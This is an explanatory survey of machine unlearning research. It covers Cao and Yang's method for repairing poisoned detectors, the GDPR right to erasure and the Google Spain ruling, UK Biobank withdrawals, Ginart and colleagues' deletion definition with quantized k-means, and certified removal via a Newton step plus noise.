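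PJScan had only 65 malicious PDFs, so it spent nearly all its running time starting and closing, and unlearning made no practical difference to that time. But retraining took 42 training rounds and unlearning took an average of 2.4, which supports the idea of continuing from the old solution. Poisoning had lowered the detection rate from 81.5% to 46.2%, and unlearning restored it to 81.5%. An equal detection rate doesn't prove that the models before poisoning and after unlearning agree on every file, but PJScan used a form of support vector machine, so training had only one solution to reach.

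### Finding the data to forget

In all these tests, Cao and Yang knew which examples to remove because they had chosen or planted them. They treated finding such examples as a separate problem. A user knows which search was embarrassing, but an operator whose spam filter suddenly gets worse may not know which of a million posts caused it.

Three years later, Cao, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning*, built KARMA, a system that searches for the poisoned examples automatically. They reported that it greatly reduced the manual work on three learning systems. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that if the operators find only part of the poisoned data, even retraining from scratch fails, because the rest stays in the data kept for training and poisons the new model. The retrained model is then no longer a useful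 standard for judging unlearning methods. *MUBox* (2025), which compared unlearning methods on image classifiers, found that how well they removed poisoning varied significantly with the type of poisoning and how it was set up.

Researchers have also continued to study unlearning in recommenders. In *Netflix and Forget*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) considered people who have gone through a break-up, a miscarriage or a death, and whose shopping and streaming sites keep reminding them of it. They developed a method for a simple and widely used type of recommender, and showed that its results were consistent with retraining. For recommenders in general, completeness and timeliness still conflict. *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (2025) describes a trade-off in existing methods between the quality of unlearning and its efficiency.

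### Do nearly all algorithms fit?

Cao and Yang wrote that "very few practical learning algorithms" could not take the adaptive form, in which each sum may depend on earlier ones. Their main argument was that gradient descent takes this form and can solve many learning problems. The gradient of the loss over a whole data set is a sum with one term per example. Chu and colleagues had included a small neural network among their ten algorithms.

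One of the known exceptions, mentioned by Chu and colleagues, is learning whether an odd number of bits in some hidden group are switched on. Unless a question involves exactly the right group, the average is the same whatever the answer is, so averages reveal almost nothing. Practical problems rarely look like this, and Cao and Yang's claim, taken literally, was reasonable.

An algorithm can take the adaptive form and still make unlearning hard, because subtracting an example from the last set of sums leaves its influence on all the earlier training steps. None of the four test systems used a neural network, so the experiments couldn't have revealed this problem.

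In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues wrote that when each query depends on earlier ones, Cao and Yang's method can produce a model arbitrarily far from the retrained one unless training uses only a small number of queries, and that deep networks use a great many. They also knew of no efficient statistical-query version of the algorithms that train deep networks. Chu and colleagues had put a neural network in this form in 2006, but they computed each gradient over all the data, while deep networks normally train on a small random batch at each step. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), by a Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning, proved that gradient training can always imitate statistical query learning, and that if the arithmetic is precise enough for the batch size, it can also learn things that statistical queries can't.

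Cao and Yang also expected that continuing from the old solution would speed up any robust iterative algorithm, whether or not it used sums. This probably does save time on a deep network. But such a network has a huge number of possible solutions, and the extra training starts from one that the deleted data helped to determine, so it may stay there, as with the three numbers in k-means.

The approach works much better when the loss is convex, as it is for support vector machines. Neel and colleagues proved this in 2020 for a method that starts from the old model, takes a small number of gradient steps on the remaining data, and adds random noise to hide any remaining difference. They credited Cao and Yang with coining the term, but thought the 2015 methods could apply "to only very structured problems". In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), Naderloui,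 Yan and colleagues still describe exact unlearning as impractical for large models. They say this has led to growing interest in inexact methods, which lack formal guarantees.

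## The European right to erasure and its reach into trained models, 2014 to 2018

The 2014 court ruling that Cao and Yang mentioned was about a search engine's list of links. In 2016 the European Union adopted a general right to have personal data erased. Neither the ruling nor the law mentions trained models, but by 2019 researchers were citing the right as a main reason to make such models forget.

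### What Google had to remove

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. A government ministry had ordered the notices to attract as many bidders as possible. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still returned links to them, although he said the matter had been settled for years. He asked Spain's data protection agency to order the newspaper to remove or change the pages and Google to stop showing them.

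The agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper, because the paper had published the notices lawfully, but upheld the one against Google. Google went to court, and the Spanish judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the 1995 data protection directive. In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the court ruled that people can have links removed from search results for their name, even when the linked page is lawful and stays online.

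The court treated Google differently from the newspaper because a name search gathers scattered pages into a profile of one person, which would otherwise be very hard to compile. Google was therefore responsible for its own use of the data. The court also held that using accurate information can become unlawful once the information is no longer relevant to its purpose, and that people don't have to prove harm to get a link removed. A person's rights normally outweigh the public's interest in finding the page through their name, with exceptions such as for people in public life. The European Commission had sided with Google on this question, arguing that people couldn't demand removal just because they wanted something forgotten.

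Google only had to remove the links from results for searches of the complainant's name. The newspaper's pages stayed online, and other searches could still find them. In a trained model, this would count as suppression rather than removal. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, noted that Google appeared to filter out links after its trained search model had produced results, rather than remove them from the model.

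By October 2014, people had asked Google to remove about half a million links, according to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. Cao and Yang cited 171,183 links removed by then. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google staff, found that about 500,000 requesters had asked Google to delist 3.2 million web addresses by May 2019. Google had delisted 44.5% of those addresses. Human reviewers made every decision, and the approval rate ranged from 3% to 100% depending on the kind of information. Only 1,000 requesters, many of them law firms and reputation management services, accounted for 16% of the addresses. By February 2025 the total had reached 6.8 million addresses, and Google had delisted 51.3% of those it had finished reviewing.

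Reviewing these requests took a lot of work, but carrying out a decision was easy because each link is a separate item that a filter can block. Liu likewise calls the right to be forgotten in general "very actionable" when a company stores its users' data in a structured way.

### What Article 17 says

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) replaced the 1995 directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. Under Article 17, people can require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay" if any of these is true:

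- The organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects, and the organisation has no overriding legitimate reason to continue. If the data are for direct marketing, the objection is enough.
- The organisation has used the data unlawfully.
- Another European or national law requires it to erase them.
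- The organisation collected the data when offering an online service to a child.

The right to erasure has five exceptions. An organisation can keep data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, or for legal claims. It can also keep data for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest if erasing them would probably make that work impossible or seriously impair it.

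One person's withdrawal would rarely do enough damage for a research group with a trained model to rely on this last exception. *Humans Forget, Machines Remember* (Fosch Villaronga, Kieseberg and Li, 2018) describes experiments in which deleting single training examples had no large effect on several common classifiers. Those examples were chosen at random, but the people who ask for deletion may have something in common, which the remaining data would then lack.

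An organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others using it that the person wants all links and copies erased. What counts as reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. The duty to erase has no such allowance. Nothing in Article 17 excuses an organisation because erasure is technically difficult, even though that difficulty is the main obstacle to erasing data from a trained model.

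The change of law made little difference to search engines, which had been handling requests since 2014. Google's weekly total of new requests rose from about 2,500 to about 3,300 in the week the regulation took effect, and had fallen to about 2,400 a month later.

Article 17 doesn't mention models or anything else computed from personal data. The regulation also doesn't define "erasure", as Fosch Villaronga and colleagues point out. So a company that had trained a model on its customers' records couldn't be sure that deleting the records was enough, and violations could bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue.

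### Is a model personal data?

The right to erasure covers only personal data, which the regulation defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In 2018 most lawyers thought of a trained model as intellectual property. On this view, data protection law applied to the records used to train a model and to some decisions made with it, but not to the model itself, so an organisation could erase the source record and keep the model.

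There is a good case for this reading. The average of five numbers isn't information about any one of the people who supplied them, and a well-trained model is supposed to be similar because it learns patterns that hold across many people. Veale and colleagues accept that removing one person from the training data would usually change such patterns very little. A wide definition of personal data also has dangers. Veale and colleagues discuss legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova's warning that the courts' approach could make even the weather personal data, if a city used it to predict how people behave.

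Veale and colleagues challenged the usual view without relying on such a wide definition. They started from attacks that recover training data from a model or reveal who was in it. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and gives the model to a company that already has other data about a few of those patients. If the company can combine the two to recover part of those patients' hospital records, the model works much like pseudonymised data, in which codes replace the names and someone keeps the key separately. The company's own data serve as the key. Under the regulation, pseudonymised data are explicitly still personal data.

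In the *Breyer* case of 2016, the Court of Justice ruled that information can be personal data even when identifying the person requires data that someone else holds. A model could therefore be personal data even if a different organisation held the data needed to identify people from it. The test is whether anyone is reasonably likely to make the identification, given the cost, time and technology available, so a model could become personal data because someone invents a better attack, even if the model itself doesn't change.

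In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union read "any information" in the definition of personal data to include information that is neither sensitive nor private. That reading could cover even the fact that a person was in a model's training data, which is all that membership inference reveals.

One of their examples was a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Attackers had used the model and a patient's demographic details to infer the patient's genetic markers, with up to 75% accuracy according to Cao and Yang. Critics doubted that this was a breach of privacy. A model that has correctly learned how genes vary with age and ancestry allows similar guesses about people who were never in the data, and erasing one patient's record wouldn't prevent those guesses. The legal argument is much stronger when the guesses are more accurate for people in the training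 data than for everyone else, which is the difference that a memorisation score measures.

Some models contain copies of their training data, which can be read without an attack. A support vector machine, for example, uses the training points that determine its boundary to classify new cases, so it often includes copies of them. If one of those points is a patient's record, erasing only the hospital's copy leaves another inside the model.

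Veale and colleagues had serious doubts about the consequences of their own argument, and called treating models as personal data "far from advisable" as a basis for future regulation. They knew of no documented attack outside research, and they thought it arbitrary for people's rights to depend on whether a model had a security flaw. To use those rights, someone would have to prove the flaw, often without the extra data needed for the attack. One possible reading of the legal right to object to the use of one's data would also give everyone in a training set a veto over the whole model.

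Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards saw two ways to erase someone from a model if it counted as personal data, which were to retrain it without that person's data or to alter the trained model. They thought the second was rarely possible, because methods like Cao and Yang's had to be built in from the start. They also thought the right would be more useful if many people exercised it together, since removing one person's data changes a model so little.

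### The claim that erasure may be impossible

Fosch Villaronga and colleagues, who first posted their paper in August 2017, were more pessimistic. They concluded that artificial intelligence systems may be unable to achieve the aims of the right to be forgotten.

Most of the technical evidence from Fosch Villaronga and colleagues is about databases. In MySQL, a widely used database program, each record points to the next so a search can follow the chain. To delete a record, the program changes the previous record's pointer to skip it, then adds its space to the list of space available for new records. The old data stay on the disk until something overwrites them, which can take a long time. More copies may survive in backups, duplicate databases and the logs that let a database recover from a crash. Overwriting some of those logs could break the database. The researchers ask which of these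 copies an organisation has to destroy before it has "erased" a record.

That question is fair, but it applies equally to a company that has never trained a model. *Eternal Sunshine of the Mechanical Mind* (2024) criticises their reasoning for assuming that data is kept in a table or database, which may not be true of machine learning. Even for databases, the evidence shows only that thorough deletion can be slow, expensive and risky, not that it is impossible.

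Besides the experiments on deleting examples, they describe tests in which anonymising the training data made classifiers much less accurate. Both kinds of test measure how well a model works when it learns from altered data, not whether a trained model can forget a record it learned from.

So in 2018 neither paper had shown what Article 17 requires of a trained model. It seems reasonable to say that erasing the source record is enough when the model has kept nothing recoverable about the person. That position is much harder to defend when the model contains a copy of the record or can reproduce it, as GPT-2 later did with a private individual's phone number. Because models memorise some records and not others, a model could contain personal data about only some customers, and its owner might not know which ones.

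An organisation that acts on the simpler reading may also make it harder to correct the model later, because Cao and Yang's method needs the record to subtract it and can't be used once the organisation has destroyed every copy.

### Did Article 17 start the field?

Cao and Yang published the paper that named machine unlearning in 2015. The European Union adopted GDPR in April 2016, and it took effect two years later. These dates don't fit well with the usual account, repeated by Liu, that the first research on unlearning was "primarily driven by Article 17 of GDPR".

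Cao and Yang may have known that the GDPR was coming, since the European Commission had proposed it in 2012, and they certainly knew about the Google ruling. But their 2015 paper mentions the law only briefly, saying that companies should honour deletion requests both to comply with it and to keep users happy. Their other examples of why people want data forgotten include a change in Facebook's privacy policy and the theft of private photos from Apple's iCloud. Three of their four test systems detected malware or spam, and unlearning was used there to repair a poisoned detector.

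Google's removal of links wasn't machine unlearning either. Cao and Yang wrote that Google Search could forget a user's raw data on request but ignored anything derived from that data.

The legal motive soon became more prominent. Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*, an article publicising the work, says that companies will increasingly have to remove data and everything derived from them to comply with laws such as the 2014 ruling. The court required far less, only that Google remove certain links from the results of searches on a person's name.

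By 2019, machine unlearning papers routinely cited the law in their introductions. Ginart and colleagues give the GDPR as an example of a legally enforced right to withdraw data, and quote the conclusion that erasure may be impossible in artificial intelligence. They use that conclusion to support the study of trained models, although the argument behind it was mostly about databases. They also say legal scholars have argued that continuing to use a model trained on deleted data could be illegal under some interpretations of the law. They cite *Humans Forget, Machines Remember* for this, but its 2017 version doesn't seem to make that argument.

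Ginart and colleagues also considered uses such as faster leave-one-out tests and markets where people could sell access to their data. But the emphasis had changed since 2015. Bourtoule and colleagues, who also cited the GDPR that year, left out poisoning. Liu's account therefore describes the work that began in 2019 better than it describes the paper that named the field.

The new emphasis changed how researchers judged success. Restoring accuracy is enough when repairing a poisoned spam filter, but accuracy can't show whether a model has forgotten one customer, because removing one person's data hardly changes it. Ginart and colleagues required the model to be equivalent to one trained without the deleted record. Article 17 contains no such test, and under the usual legal view in 2018, a company that had erased the record didn't have to change the model.

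## Deletion requests at UK Biobank and a formal definition, 2019

Ginart and colleagues begin *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them received from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. In it, UK Biobank told researchers that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on UK Biobank records.

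UK Biobank participants can ask it to stop contacting them, to also stop collecting new information about them, or to stop all further use of their data. Only the last of these three levels of withdrawal, "no further use", requires UK Biobank to destroy the data it already has, but its *Privacy notice* warns that UK Biobank can't remove data from research that has already taken place. That clearly covers published results, but it's less clear whether it covers a trained model, which researchers may go on using for years. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers keep trained models, and share them if the models can't reproduce participants' records. The document sets no rule for participants who withdraw after a model has been trained.

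### The same distribution as retraining

Ginart and colleagues wanted a precise definition of deletion that would also work when training involves random choices. Let $D$ be a data set, $D_{-i}$ the same data without point $i$, and $A(D)$ the model that a learning algorithm $A$ produces from $D$. A deletion operation $R$ takes the data, the trained model and the number of the point to delete, and returns a new model. It meets the definition if, for every data set and every point,

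$$R(D, A(D), i) =_d A(D_{-i})$$

where $=_d$ means "has the same probability distribution as". Every possible model must be exactly as likely after deletion as it would be after retraining without the point.

Cao and Yang had accepted any model that retraining could have produced, but when training is random, this standard can let information leak. Suppose retraining without a certain patient's record would produce model X half the time and model Y the other half. A badly designed deletion operation could return X if the patient had diabetes and Y if not. Retraining could have produced either model, but which one is returned reveals the patient's diagnosis. The definition rules this out because X and Y must each appear half the time, whatever the patient's record contained.

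Ginart and colleagues also mention a looser definition that only limits how far the two distributions can differ, which is the idea behind certified removal.

Any algorithm can meet the strict definition by retraining from scratch, so the only difficulty is the amount of computation required. Meeting it does not guarantee privacy, which can be hard to achieve even with unlimited computing power. A system that published its entire data set could meet the definition, as long as it left the deleted record out of the next version.

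### A stream of requests

An organisation doesn't know in advance who will ask for deletion. Ginart and colleagues therefore considered a stream of $m$ requests and required a correct model after each one. They measured the total time for the original training and all the deletions, divided by $m$.

Training has to read each of the $n$ data points at least once, so it takes time at least proportional to $n$. Averaged over $m$ deletion requests, the time per request is therefore at least of order $n/m$, even if the deletions themselves take no time. With a million points and 1,000 requests, this lower bound is 1,000 points per request, while retraining after every request means reading almost a million points each time. Ginart and colleagues call an algorithm "deletion efficient" if its average time per request grows no faster than this lower bound.

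In practice, requests may arrive in batches. In *Handling of participant withdrawals in the future*, a discussion on UK Biobank's forum, one researcher listed four recent withdrawal notices, dated from May 2023 to August 2025. UK Biobank has put the total number of withdrawals at fewer than 1,000. A research group that retrained after each notice would have retrained only four times in over two years, so faster deletion would have saved it much less than the comparison with 1,000 separate retrainings suggests. Faster deletion is more useful to a company that receives requests every day and can't wait to combine them.

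### Four ways to make deletion cheaper

Ginart and colleagues proposed four design principles: linearity, laziness, modularity and quantization.

Linearity means building a model from sums, so that the system can delete a point by subtracting its contribution, as in Cao and Yang's method. This works for linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted features. Deletion time depends on the number of features, not on the size of the data set.

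A lazy algorithm postpones its work until someone asks for a prediction. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training data and labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored ones. Deleting a record from storage is enough to make the classifier forget it, but predictions are slower and the training data has to be kept with the model.

In a modular design, each part of the model depends on only some of the data, so deleting data affects only the parts that depend on it. For example, each tree in a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, could learn from a different portion of the data. Sharded training, also from 2019, applies this principle to neural networks.

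Quantization means rounding, so that a small change in the data usually doesn't change the model. A decision tree might normally separate patients at age 47.3, and deleting one person's record could move that threshold. If the tree can use only multiples of ten, the threshold will usually stay the same.

Ginart and colleagues tested quantization and modularity on k-means, which groups points by repeatedly moving each group's centre to the average of its points.

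### Quantized k-means

Quantized k-means rounds the centres to points on a grid. Training works as follows:

1. Choose starting centres at random from the data, favouring points far from those already chosen, and save them.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centre and compute the average of each group.
3. Shift the grid by a random amount and round each average to the nearest grid point. These are the new centres.
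4. Save the averages, the rounded centres, the group sizes and the shift.
5. Repeat from step 2, for at most ten rounds in the experiments, and stop early if a round makes the fit worse.

Very small groups get an extra correction that mixes in the previous centre, because a single point could otherwise move their average a long way.

To delete a point, the system goes back through the saved rounds. In each one, it removes the point from its group's average and rounds the result again with the saved shift. If none of the rounded centres change, the point made no difference to any later round, so the system keeps the final centres and corrects only the saved averages and group sizes. If any rounded centre changes, or the point was one of the starting centres, the system retrains from scratch.

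Suppose a group has 1,000 points with an average of 0.512, and the grid points are 0.05 apart, at 0.50, 0.55 and so on. The average rounds to 0.50. Deleting a point at 0.9 gives

$$\frac{1000 \times 0.512 - 0.9}{999} \approx 0.5116$$

which still rounds to 0.50, so there is nothing to recompute. The centre moves to 0.55 only if the average passes 0.525. Even deleting points at 0, which raises the average as fast as possible if no values are negative, would take 25 deletions to do that.

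The random shift ensures that no data set always has its average next to a rounding boundary. In the example, the average moves by about 0.0004, so the chance that a randomly placed boundary falls between the old and new averages is about 0.0004/0.05, or 0.8%. With twice as many points, a deletion would move the average half as far and make retraining half as likely, but retraining would take twice as long. These effects cancel out, so the expected time per deletion doesn't grow with the size of the data set. It does grow with a finer grid or more dimensions, since there are more boundaries to cross.

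The published pseudocode doesn't quite meet the definition, because it draws new random shifts whenever it retrains. In one round of the example, retraining without the deleted point could put the centre anywhere from 0.4866 to 0.5366, with about a 0.8% chance of putting it between 0.4866 and 0.4870. The original training could only have put it between 0.4870 and 0.5370. The deletion operation can therefore reach the lowest values only if the check fails and the new shift then lands there, which has a probability of 0.8% of 0.8%, or about 0.006%. The difference is tiny, but the definition requires the probabilities to be equal. Reusing the saved shifts when retraining would remove the difference.

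### Divide-and-conquer k-means

Divide-and-conquer k-means splits the data into random batches and runs k-means on each. It then runs k-means on the centres from all the batches to get the final centres. To delete a point, it reruns k-means only on the batch that contained the point, then repeats the final step.

The largest data set in the experiments had just over a million records of network traffic. Ginart and colleagues' rule for choosing the number of batches gives 64, with about 16,000 records in each. Each batch has 11 centres, so the final step has 704 points to group. A deletion therefore involves fewer than 17,000 points instead of a million. More batches make each one quicker to rerun, but they add points to the final step and tend to produce worse groups.

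In theory, both methods can match the $n/m$ lower bound only if the number of deletions is at most about the square root of the number of points. For a million points, that is about 1,000 deletions.

### Speed and quality

Ginart and colleagues trained each method once on six data sets, then deleted 1,000 randomly chosen points one at a time. For comparison, they retrained ordinary k-means after every deletion. In the table, "extra loss" is the increase in the sum of squared distances from the points to their nearest centres, compared with ordinary k-means.

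| Data set | Points | Dimensions | Quantized: speedup | Quantized: extra loss | Divide-and-conquer: speedup | Divide-and-conquer: extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cells | 12,009 | 10 | 163× | 15.8% | 16× | 43.9% |
| Forest cover | 15,120 | 52 | 13× | 3.3% | 13× | 1.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 784 | 2.2× | 11.0% | 25× | 1.4% |
| Hand postures | 74,975 | 15 | 64× | 1.4% | 23× | 3.4% |
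| Synthetic clusters | 100,000 | 25 | 526× | 1.9% | 34× | 0.3% |
| Network traffic | 1,018,298 | 115 | 584× | 1.8% | 71× | 11.8% |

The paper reports an average speedup of over 100 times across the two methods. Quantized k-means averaged about 226 times and divide-and-conquer about 30. The quantized method was very fast on some data sets but barely helped with the handwritten digits. Each digit image has 784 pixels, so a deletion has many chances to push some coordinate of a centre across a rounding boundary.

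Most of the groupings were only slightly worse than those from ordinary k-means, but the groupings of mouse cells were clearly worse. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the known cell types, ordinary k-means scored 0.36, quantized k-means 0.34 and divide-and-conquer 0.29. On the forest cover data, both new methods scored slightly higher than ordinary k-means.

Random deletions are also a fairly easy test. Someone who knew the starting centres could force quantized k-means to retrain on every request by asking to delete one of them each time.

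K-means is also much simpler than most of the models people want to correct. Ginart and colleagues suggested that rounding the gradient steps might help with neural networks, but they didn't test this. They thought large networks might need approximate deletion. They also assumed one model, one database and one data point per person, whereas a UK Biobank participant may have contributed questionnaires, scans and blood tests to many models.

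### What the definition leaves out

A model can meet the definition while copies of the deleted record survive elsewhere. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* describes a plan to enforce withdrawals on its cloud platform from April 2026 by blocking researchers' access to certain files until they complete an update. But for years UK Biobank had also let researchers download data to their own computers. In April 2026, it discovered that sellers on a Chinese website were offering participants' records, without names. It believes nobody bought them. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) recommends removing older downloads from researchers' computers as far as possible and auditing whether researchers have deleted them.

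Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) proposed a wider definition in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*. It covers an organisation's whole memory and everything it has sent to others. After a deletion, all of this must be exactly, or almost exactly, as it would have been if the person had never supplied the data. An organisation that has sold someone's record can't meet this standard, because it can't take the record back. They described a weaker version for organisations that share data but pass on deletion requests.

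Earlier versions of a model cause a similar problem. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that an attacker who can query a nearest-neighbour classifier before and after a deletion can sometimes reconstruct the deleted record completely. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that even after exact unlearning in a language model, an attacker with the old model, or saved outputs from it, could use the new model to recover more of the deleted text than the old one alone revealed.

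Even someone who sees only the new model may learn about a deleted record if people's deletion requests depended on the old model. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, give an example in which the model is a sum. The data are either −2, −1 and 2, with a sum of −1, or −2, 1 and 2, with a sum of 1. Everyone whose number has the same sign as the published sum asks for deletion, which leaves only the 2 in the first case and only the −2 in the second. Anyone who knows how people reacted can tell from the new sum whether one of the deleted numbers was −1 or 1, although the deletion was exact. Ginart and colleagues exclude this case from their definition by assuming that requests don't depend on the model, but people may well ask for deletion because of something a model revealed.

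The definition also gives users no way to check that a deletion took place. Garg and colleagues point out that proving deletion is impossible in general, because a dishonest organisation could keep a secret copy. They note possible exceptions, such as when the organisation's storage has a known limit.

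## Certified removal: a proved bound on what remains, 2019

Besides their exact definition, Ginart and colleagues had mentioned a looser one that only limits how much the result can differ from retraining. Later in 2019, Chuan Guo, Tom Goldstein, Awni Hannun and Laurens van der Maaten developed a method based on the looser definition. They called its guarantee certified removal in their paper, *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*.

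An unlearned model's parameters can be very close to the retrained model's and still reveal the deleted data. Suppose a model has one weight that stays at exactly zero unless a certain customer's record is in the training data. Unlearning might shrink that weight to 0.001, but anyone who sees that value can tell that the record was used. Guo and colleagues therefore mask what remains with random noise, an idea they took from differential privacy.

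### From differential privacy to certified removal

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and others introduced in 2006, is a property of a randomised procedure, such as training a model. A procedure has it at level ε if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of every possible set of results by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. Procedures usually achieve this by adding enough noise to hide the largest effect one record could have.

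Certified removal puts the same limit on a different comparison. In the notation of the exact definition, it requires

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[R(D, A(D), i) \in T]}{\Pr[A(D_{-i}) \in T]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

for every data set, every point and every set of models $T$. If ε is zero, this is the exact definition again. If ε is 0.1, the probabilities can differ by a factor of 1.105, so a kind of model that retraining produces 10% of the time must appear between 9.0% and 11.1% of the time after removal. If ε is 1, the factor is 2.72 and the range is 3.7% to 27.2%.

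The factor also limits what an observer can learn. An observer who at first thinks a model is equally likely to have been retrained or put through the removal can become at most 52.5% sure of either when ε is 0.1, and at most 73% sure when ε is 1. A weaker form of the guarantee adds a second number, δ, which *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) describes as a small probability with which the strict limit may fail.

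### One Newton step

The method is for linear classifiers with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. When training finishes, the gradient of the total loss is zero, because the records' pulls on the parameters balance. Without one record they no longer balance, and the gradient on the remaining data shows which way the parameters need to move. How far they need to move depends on how quickly the gradient changes, which is the information in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A Newton step combines the two:

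$$w^- = w^* - H^{-1} \nabla L(w^*, D_r)$$

where $w^*$ stands for the trained parameters, $D_r$ for the retain set and $H$ for the Hessian on that set.

An example with the five numbers 2, 8, 10, 12 and 18 shows what a Newton step leaves behind. Suppose a model with a single parameter $w$ estimates their average as $e^w$, and its loss on a number $x$ is $e^w - xw$. The total loss is lowest when $e^w$ is 10. Without the 18, the gradient is $4e^w - 32$, which equals 8 at the old parameter, and the second derivative is $4e^w$, or 40. The Newton step lowers $w$ by 8/40, which changes the estimate from 10 to 8.19. Retraining without the 18 would give exactly 8. The gradient has fallen from 8 to 0.75, so the step has removed most of the 18's influence, but a little remains because the second derivative changes as $w$ changes.

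### Noise that hides the remainder

Guo and colleagues add the noise before training. They draw a random vector $b$ and add $b \cdot w$ to the loss, so that training ends where the ordinary gradient equals $-b$ instead of zero. If $b$ was 0 in the example, the model after the Newton step is exactly the one that retraining on the four remaining numbers would have produced with $b = -0.75$. If 0 and −0.75 are almost equally likely values of $b$, an observer can learn almost nothing from the leftover gradient.

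One of the noise distributions has a scale $s$, and shifting it by a distance $r$ changes any probability by a factor of at most $e^{r/s}$. If the leftover gradient cannot exceed 0.75, a scale of 7.5 gives an ε of 0.1. This noise makes the model less accurate, since a typical draw of 7.5 in either direction would have made the original estimate 8.5 or 11.5 instead of 10. The method works much better on large data sets. With a thousand copies of each number, removing one 18 would leave a gradient of about 0.0006, and far less noise would hide it.

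Adding noise is unnecessary when the goal is to correct a model and traces of the deleted data can remain. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, use a similar correction to remove outliers and biased data. They aim for accurate parameters, and their method needs only the forget set and a sample of the retain set.

Each removal leaves a small gradient, and these can add up, so the owner has an error budget. In the example, noise with a scale of 7.5 and a promised ε of 1 allow a total leftover of 7.5, enough for ten removals that leave 0.75 each. The owner has to retrain with a newly drawn $b$ before the total exceeds this limit.

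A general formula greatly overestimated the leftover gradient, so Guo and colleagues calculated a tighter bound from the data for each removal. They also found that the handwritten digits needing the largest Newton steps were oddly written. Unusual records, which models are more likely to memorise, are therefore also harder to remove.

### Ten thousand removals from a scene classifier

Guo and colleagues tested the method on four data sets.

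| Data set | Task | Time to remove one record | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Telling handwritten 3s from 8s | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| LSUN | Classifying photographs of scenes | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| SST | Classifying film reviews as positive or negative | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| SVHN | Reading house numbers | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

Only the MNIST classifier worked directly on the raw data. For LSUN, a large network already trained on Instagram photographs turned each of a million images into a list of features, and the linear classifier learned from those. With ε at 1 and δ at 0.0001, the classifier could support over 10,000 removals before retraining. Its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary classifier that supported none. The loss comes from the noise and from the stronger penalty on large weights, which keeps the leftover gradients small. The model is therefore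 less accurate from the start, even if nobody asks for deletion.

The film review classifier used features from a pretrained language model in the same way. In both cases the guarantee covers only the records used to train the last layer. Guo and colleagues treated the pretrained networks as public, and their method does not remove the influence of anyone's photograph among the Instagram images.

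For the house numbers, they assumed no public data were available and trained the feature network with differential privacy. They compared this with making the whole network differentially private, and set both up to cover ten removals. At an ε of about 0.1, their combination was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the fully private network.

### Does differential privacy already suffice?

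The fully private network needed no change to remove a record. Differentially private training produces a model that is about as likely as it would have been without any given person, so leaving the model alone counts as certified removal. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) state this as a formal proposition in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*. A model can also allow removal without being private. For example, a record can be removed perfectly from a nearest-neighbour classifier, but the classifier isn't private at all while the record is still in storage.

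Bourtoule and colleagues objected that differential privacy limits each record's influence but does not eliminate it. Eliminating it for every record would require an ε of zero, and the model could then learn nothing from its data. With differential privacy alone, a deletion request would leave the model unchanged, and the person's record would contribute as much as before.

Taken strictly, this objection also rules out certified removal, which leaves a trace whenever ε is above zero. But differential privacy needs enough noise to hide the whole influence of any record, because nobody knows in advance who will ask for deletion. In certified removal, the noise only has to hide the influence that remains after the Newton step, which is why the house number reader could be so much more accurate for the same ε.

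The gap grows when many people request deletion at once. A model that is private at level ε for one record is private only at level $k\varepsilon$ for a group of $k$, so guaranteeing an ε of 1 for a group of 100 requires training at an ε of 0.01. The variance of the noise then has to grow at least as fast as the square of the group's size, according to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025).

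Differential privacy has the advantage of protecting people before they ask for deletion. Certified removal's guarantee doesn't cover the original model, so attacks that compare it with the new one still work. If a differentially private model is never changed, an attacker has no second version to compare it with. For a person worried about leaks, differential privacy at a small ε is arguably the better protection, but it is harder to defend as an answer to someone who has withdrawn permission to use their data.

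### Longer streams and accuracy on new data

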